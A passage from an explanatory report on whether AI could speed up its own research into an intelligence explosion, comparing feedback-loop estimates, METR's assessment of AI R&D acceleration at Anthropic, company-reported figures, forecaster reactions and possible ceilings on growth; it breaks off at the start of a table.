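- **An average hides any recent rise.** If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came in the last four of the 16 points, the figure for those points would be about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point probably is increasing.

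They describe another way to estimate the missing factor, which is to multiply the share of the research budget that a company spends on running AI by a measure of how much better AI substitutes for more AI. Estimates of this measure from existing studies range from 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would barely be enough. However, these studies date from 2023, and AI companies have not published how much they spend on running AI for research.

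The calculation therefore suggests that the loop was somewhat more likely than not to be below the threshold in mid-2026, but it cannot show by how much. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### An explosion through software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more dramatic answer in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI took over all software research and the supply of chips then stopped growing. A company with enough computing power to train a leading model can also run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that it could probably run hundreds of thousands in 2025, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

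They illustrate the loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two AIs. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (six, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before, which corresponds to a return to research of 1.

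Eth and Davidson's main evidence that the real figure is above 1 comes from image recognition. Epoch AI compared gains in the efficiency of training image-recognition systems with growth in the number of researchers, and estimated a return of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles, with linear programming at 1.1. Preliminary work suggested that the return for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

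The range for image recognition includes both returns that would speed up progress and returns that would let it slow down. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 1.4, each later doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and the equation goes to infinity in under six months. With a return of 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Progress could still be very fast while slowing down. Forethought calculates that even a return of 0.7 would make AI software about 30 times better in just under a year.

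The estimate of 1.4 treats the number of researchers as the whole research input, but computing power was also growing quickly during those years. If some of the progress came from more experiments rather than more people, the return to people alone is lower than 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That does not settle whether the feedback can sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find even in the version of the example that explodes.

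### Experiments, training time and data

AI systems that replace human researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other research training. If each idea needs a fixed amount of computing power to test, a million extra researchers waiting for the same chips would add almost nothing. But if good researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, adding more of these researchers would still help.

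In economics, two inputs are complements when a shortage of one makes the other much less useful, and substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which describes researchers and computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy more of whichever becomes cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the leading models.

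Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a test that used 100 chips for a day needs only 50, so the company can run twice as many tests without buying more chips. This works if small tests are informative. However, a study by Hans Gundlach and others found that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, small tests won't reveal the best improvements, and even good algorithms will help little without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this pattern could change. Companies may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were building ever larger systems, and if the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well at a small scale.

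Training time raises a similar problem. Eth and Davidson think efficiency gains could progressively shorten training runs, which would let the loop keep speeding up. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner cannot use the same gain to train a stronger model. Ord concludes from his work on generation time that growth to infinity is harder than economic models of this kind suggest.

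Data could also run short. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. Filtering probably helps only once, but AI can produce other kinds of data, such as practice environments, so this shortage may ease as AI improves. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data.

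### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research. In his model, a small gain in AI research ability leads to further gains in later rounds, and the gains grow from round to round if

R = χ × a / σ

is greater than 1. Here a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

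The fraction of the benefit that survives, χ, depends on how a company works as well as on its AI. If a is 3, σ is 2 and χ is 50%, R is 0.75 and the gains die away. If better testing raises χ to 80%, R is 1.2 and the gains grow, even though the AI is no more capable. A team with many people can have a higher χ than an AI that works entirely alone, if most of the AI's results fail the company's tests.

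Burtsev's model also separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up a company's progress but leaves R the same, because the extra resources speed up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally. A company can therefore make very fast progress with R below 1. R can also pass 1 without any visible change, because the amplification is slow at first. The length of the development cycle limits how fast gains can amplify. With R at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, small gains grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however much the company spends.

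The model also implies that two competing companies could sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose each has an R of 0.7, and improvements spread between them through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. If this transfer adds 0.4 for each company, R for the two together is 1.1. Someone who measured only the feedback inside one company would miss the acceleration.

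Burtsev's numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Burtsev acknowledges that the condition is close to that of Cunningham and colleagues, so the two models are not independent evidence that the loop will pass the threshold.

In both models, acceleration can start and then stop. In Burtsev's, σ rises as researchers use up the opportunities of one approach to AI, until R falls below 1 again. A new approach could restart the process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of training much more than others. The parts that AI does not improve then limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can only get twice as fast.

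In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that people could keep finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' cost trend came from only one run, so it shows a possible pattern, not a general limit.

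### Naam's estimate

Naam gives the lowest figure, arguing that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that several kinds of diminishing returns act together. More computing power for training adds less and less ability, as does more time for a model to think, and more AI activity adds surprisingly little research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he says that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6 times.

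If that relationship held as a power law, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available, and extra thinking may improve the experiments without adding to their number. So the comparison is better evidence of a bottleneck than of how much AI contributes to research.

In the follow-up, Naam also disputes the assumption, behind the models of an explosion, that research output grows at least in proportion to the number of researchers. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam collected, large teams of agents often gained very little on harder problems. Each tenfold increase in agents brought the same improvement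 as the last, or less. With returns that weak, adding researchers could not keep up with problems that get harder by a fixed percentage at every doubling.

The best reply is that AI research contains many separate problems that agents can work on side by side. Naam agrees that more agents speed up the work and doubts only that they make the group more intelligent. He thinks large teams of today's agents may not produce the conceptual breakthroughs that the loop needs. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which suggests that large teams can sometimes solve very hard problems. Naam answers that the number of agents does not show how much the last few thousand contributed. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

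The estimates can be put on one scale, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | How much research AI does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About 1.4, possibly 0.8 to 2.4 | All software research | Past gains in image recognition |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A little under 0.6 | As much as it did from early 2025 to 2026 | Benchmark scores and engineers' own estimates |
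| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | Present-day systems | Company data and diminishing returns |

Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from how much of the research AI does. Once AI does everything, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, a doubling raised research effort by less than half, partly because AI was doing only some of the work. The rest of the difference comes from the return to research, which is 1.4 in one case and 1 in the other. With a return of 1, Eth and Davidson's fully automated company would be exactly at the threshold, and its progress would be exponential.

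A feedback loop that is too weak today could therefore become self-sustaining as AI takes over more tasks. Naam doubts that automation alone would be enough, because he thinks the extra AI researchers would add much less than Eth and Davidson suppose. The most useful new evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned research teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power and measured their progress.

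### Narrow and broad capability

All these estimates treat capability as one quantity, but the loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability doing the same if each gain in efficiency added less to broad capability than the one before, for example because there was too little data about ordinary work.

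The division probably depends on how easily a computer can check the answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. It also points out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks. If the paper is right, the ECI and similar scores may overstate how much each new model helps with open-ended research.

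Their evidence includes the experiment that Salvaggio cited, in which researchers graded agents' attempts at the questions addressed in their own unpublished conference papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents had six days but gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and neither agent spent half of its budget. More money would probably not have helped much, since the agents stopped with money and time left.

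The test covered only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided the risk of reviewer bias by measuring results instead of asking for opinions. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents did badly even though a computer could check the result, so checkable answers may be less of an advantage when each check is expensive and the solution requires a new idea.

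Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research is checkable enough for AI to master it as it mastered competitive programming. The disagreement matters for the strength of the loop, because an AI that can only make existing methods faster will eventually run out of things to speed up. If it could also invent methods, progress in one area might spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise its benchmark score, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every other task.

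In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, Robin Hanson bets that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, not a few general methods that an AI could discover. He observes that people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other difficult jobs well, but a country that trained everyone mainly in mathematics would not get rich. If he is right, companies would have to develop AI separately for a great many kinds of work, and a system that was superhuman at coding could remain mediocre elsewhere. Nobody has settled whether such general methods exist, and Hanson says he has been hearing the question since he began learning about AI in 1984.

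AI that is useful throughout the economy could also strengthen the loop by earning money to buy more chips, which make better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that if AI did 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research, these loops together would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much less in chip research.

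The 13% figure is so low because their equations assume that AI output can always make up for slow growth in the tasks that only people can do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that in a more realistic economy, those tasks would hold back the rest, and adding more AI workers would bring smaller and smaller gains. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI could overcome them if it took over new tasks quickly enough.

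Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will limit AI's effects more than its capability will. On their view, the part of the loop that depends on customers would be slow even with excellent AI. AI companies can spend more than they earn from customers for a while, because investors fund much of that spending in the expectation of later profits.

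## What AI laboratories have measured of AI speeding up AI research

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could only estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop from public benchmarks, surveys and the history of other technologies. Anthropic then gave METR access to many of its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures, which suggest a smaller effect.

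### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, code volume and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models.

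The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

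METR's overall judgement is more cautious than the confidence interval. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but says this number is very uncertain. At that figure, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the pace, and everything else for about 0.2. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but it still thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

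Faster growth in spending and other inputs may also explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by Imas and Garicano that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

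Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual speed is different from the speed of the whole company.

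There is good reason for this caution. IBM describes METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, in which 16 programmers did some of their usual tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

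Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate AI's effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated earlier in 2026 that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and some progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

Counts of code are even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues disagreed. By the third quarter, the figure was more than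 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). If code were a good measure of research, progress would have sped up about fivefold between the two quarters, and no published METR finding suggests that it did.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

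METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders can see roughly how much the pace of progress has changed but cannot check METR's reasoning about whether anything is likely to stop it.

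Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR, which had access to the private version of the report, compared it with the public one and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

### What the companies report about themselves

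In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Naam points out that on Anthropic's chart, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but did none alone. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate depends on how well an AI can judge who led it.

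OpenAI measured how often its agents finish the work that researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which it published on 18 November, estimates that in October the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

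Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the average success rate can change even when the agents do not. It rises faster than the agents' ability if researchers learn to give them only suitable work, and more slowly if researchers start to hand over harder work, as OpenAI thinks they have. Many successes also involve human help. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which covered January to July, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

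Agents do far more work at OpenAI than these rates suggest, because each researcher runs several at once. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. Most ideas still come from people. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the November report, says that researchers who worked on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. The article also says that OpenAI's score on its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models since late 2024. That is only about 17% faster, although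 the two figures cover different periods and different sets of models.

On another measure, OpenAI's progress sped up sharply. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures barely improved over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. Ord worries that this pattern comes from how OpenAI made the measurements. If the jump is real, AI is probably not the main cause. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

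Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

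A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). AI's contribution may have grown quickly between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have credited AI with more than the data support. Both accounts could also be true. As research gets harder, AI could be supplying the extra effort needed to keep the index rising at the same rate, so a steady rate of progress does not show that AI is contributing nothing.

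The speedup itself may also differ between companies. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Google DeepMind gained much less from AI than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents. If so, METR's figure applies to the company where AI speeds up research the most, and the industry as a whole has sped up less.

### Why real research looks so much harder than benchmarks

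AI agents appear more capable on METR's time-horizon benchmark than in the companies' own records. On that benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people about three hours. For newer models, forecasters often estimate the task length from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that it doubles with every five extra points. Naam compared such estimates with the companies' data and found that, at the same 80% success rate, agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

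Some of this gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, while OpenAI's researchers are experts who know the code and might finish it up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, a nine-hour benchmark task would take them less than an hour, and the gap would shrink to three- or fourfold.

Another part comes from how people choose and mark the tasks. Unlike benchmark tasks, real requests are often vague and sometimes impossible, and the tools an agent depends on may fail. Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for these problems. Automatic marking is also lenient. In March 2026, one of METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

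Naam's figure of 16 minutes also depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the task length at which they succeed about half the time is roughly ten times greater. Naam also notes that, in data from the first seven months of the year, the agents failed at 14% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Errors have little time to build up in such short tasks, so the obstacle must often be something other than length, such as an unclear request or missing knowledge about the project.

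Epoch AI measured the same gap on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Some of these weaknesses would matter a great deal in AI research, where most first attempts fail.

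Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the ECI, but on Epoch's own work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. METR's 1.9 comes from an index of the same kind, so a doubling on it may not mean a doubling in research ability. The error could go in either direction, since METR says the index has sometimes understated how quickly the models' practical effects were growing. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be wary of Anthropic's 26%.

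Agents that handle many short tasks but need correcting on long ones can still save a research team a lot of time, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from this kind of help. The agents' weakness on long tasks matters more for forecasts of full automation. A project that takes months contains hundreds of short tasks, and an agent that fails one in five of them will soon need help unless it can notice and fix its own mistakes.

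### What a doubling says about the loop

METR's result is fairly good evidence that the loop is operating at Anthropic, since the company's AI has probably helped it produce better models sooner. The result does not show that the loop could sustain itself, because a loop much too weak to do so could also double the pace.

Suppose that new staff, extra chips and other outside inputs would by themselves produce one unit of progress a year. Suppose also that each unit makes AI better at research, which leads to another half unit. That half leads to a quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on. The total is

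1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

This loop has a strength of 0.5, half of what it would need to sustain itself. It doubles the pace, which then stays at that level as long as the outside inputs keep growing at the same rate. In general, a loop of strength s multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − s) if s is below 1. A loop with the estimated strength of a little under 0.6, from comparing 9% with the 15% threshold, would multiply the pace by nearly 2.5.

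The calculation for Anthropic is more complicated, because the index also rises when the company trains larger models. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress. If so, and if AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress in algorithms, which again corresponds to a strength of about 0.5. But this assumes that the pace has settled. In a loop with a strength above 1, the pace would also double, but it would then keep rising.

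The figure of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. It does not show how the rate changed during the past year or how it will change next. A steady rise in points on the ECI represents exponential growth, since every doubling of training compute adds about the same number of points. A doubling of the pace could therefore be a step from slower to faster exponential growth, or an early stage of growth that is steeper than exponential. The table shows three ways progress could continue at a company that, between October 2025 and October 2026, made as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace.

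| Total progress since October 2025, in years at the old pace | Pace stays doubled (exponential) | Pace is 3 in the second year and 4 in the third (super-exponential) | Every two further years' worth takes half as long as the last (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| July 2027 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 6 |
| October 2027 | 4 | 5 | Infinite |
| October 2028 | 6 | 9 | No value |

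All three continuations fit METR's main result equally well, but the last is impossible if rounds of improvement cannot keep getting shorter. Another year of scores should show whether the pace has doubled once or is still rising, but finite data could not distinguish singular growth from growth that is only very fast. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, which would be evidence against a single step, but it gives this as one of several reasons its estimate might be too low.

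Outsiders would learn more from generation times, but little about them is public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. The gaps of a month or two between these models may not be generation times, because a company can develop several models at once and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether any of these did much to help build the next.

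### How forecasters responded

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

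The original scenario's accuracy so far depends on the measure. According to Mowshowitz, a doubling of the pace of progress puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Both can be right, because the scenario assumed that AI would need to handle long tasks before it could speed up research this much. Instead, large numbers of agents directed by people seem to have produced the speed-up mostly through shorter tasks. That makes early acceleration a less reliable sign that full automation is near.

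Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation from Anthropic's own figures by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and automation plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work AI has already taken over. OpenAI says in its September report that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision by March 2028.

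The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two sets of forecasts are not about exactly the same event, but they clearly differ on how far the recent acceleration will go. Even Erdil's 20% is high for an event of this size within little more than two years.

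## Where the growth would stop

According to Ord, something would probably slow a real intelligence explosion before capability became infinite, and the growth curve would bend into an S, steep in the middle and flat at the top. Whether the result counted as a singularity would depend largely on the level at which the curve flattened.

### How a rising curve becomes an S

The simplest S-curve comes from the logistic equation:

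dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

The first term, kA, gives ordinary exponential growth in capability, A. The second term is a drag that rises with the square of A, and K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1% of K, the drag cancels 1% of the growth. At half of K it cancels half, and at K it cancels all of it.

In the table, both quantities start at 1 and at first double about once a year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000.

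| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

For the first five years, the two columns are too close to distinguish with rough measurements. The S-curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, which it reaches around year 10, at half its ceiling. After that, each year adds less than the one before.

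Faster kinds of growth can level off too. Ord's general version is dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where the drag g(A) starts near zero and eventually equals f(A). Hyperbolic growth gives even less warning than exponential growth that it is about to level off. Suppose capability would grow at a rate of A² without drag, going from 1 to infinity in exactly one year, and the same kind of drag imposes a ceiling of 1,000. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising until capability reaches 500, about two days after it would have become infinite. Two days later, capability is at 990 and has almost stopped growing.

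It is therefore risky to announce that growth has already started to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, according to Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which suggests a ceiling of roughly four hours. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the lower bound was about twice the suggested ceiling.

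Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the data could not rule out a plateau, not to offer a firm forecast. Their second model is more useful than the first. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for their training in step-by-step reasoning. As the first curve flattens, the second takes over, and the combined curve can look exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Kurzweil's chain of computing technologies works the same way, though past breakthroughs do not guarantee the next one.

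Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They did not dispute the exponential rise, but they found that the scale is uneven. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A future bend in the chart might therefore come from the tasks rather than from a limit on AI's abilities.

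### Six possible ceilings

Ord lists six places where an explosion could level off, beginning with the highest.

1. *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner cannot beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. *From AGI to ASI* describes a theoretical agent called AIXI, which achieves the best possible average score over all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it.
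2. *Intelligence per unit of resource.* With perfect hardware and algorithms, a mind would still have limited energy and matter. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A civilisation spreading outwards gains resources in proportion to the cube of time at best, which is far slower than exponential growth.
3. *The hardware paradigm.* The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023, and no more.
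4. *The algorithmic paradigm.* The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumed that GPT-6 would need 10^29 for training. If no neural network could ever close that gap, AI would hit this ceiling while a better design remained possible.
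5. *Training data.* Much useful knowledge is missing from the data, such as how a surgeon judges tissue by touch. *From AGI to ASI* asks what a modern model could do if its training text contained only the science known before Newton. It would be very unlikely to work its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.
6. *Earlier stalls.* The first self-improving AI may have a weakness that it cannot repair. For example, its successors might become so complicated that it could no longer change one part without breaking another.

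Growth stops at the lowest ceiling in force at the time. A new kind of chip or algorithm could lift the third or fourth ceiling and start another S-curve, but an AI stuck at the sixth might be unable to find one, in which case people would have to restart the process. Ord points out that some writers assume an explosion would reach the first ceiling, and then treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational or all-knowing. If explosions can stop below that ceiling, two of them might end at very different levels.

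### From human speed to machine speed

Ord describes an explosion in four phases by combining a ceiling on capability with a minimum generation time. In the table's example, every round raises capability by 50% until it nears the ceiling.

| Phase | What happens | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
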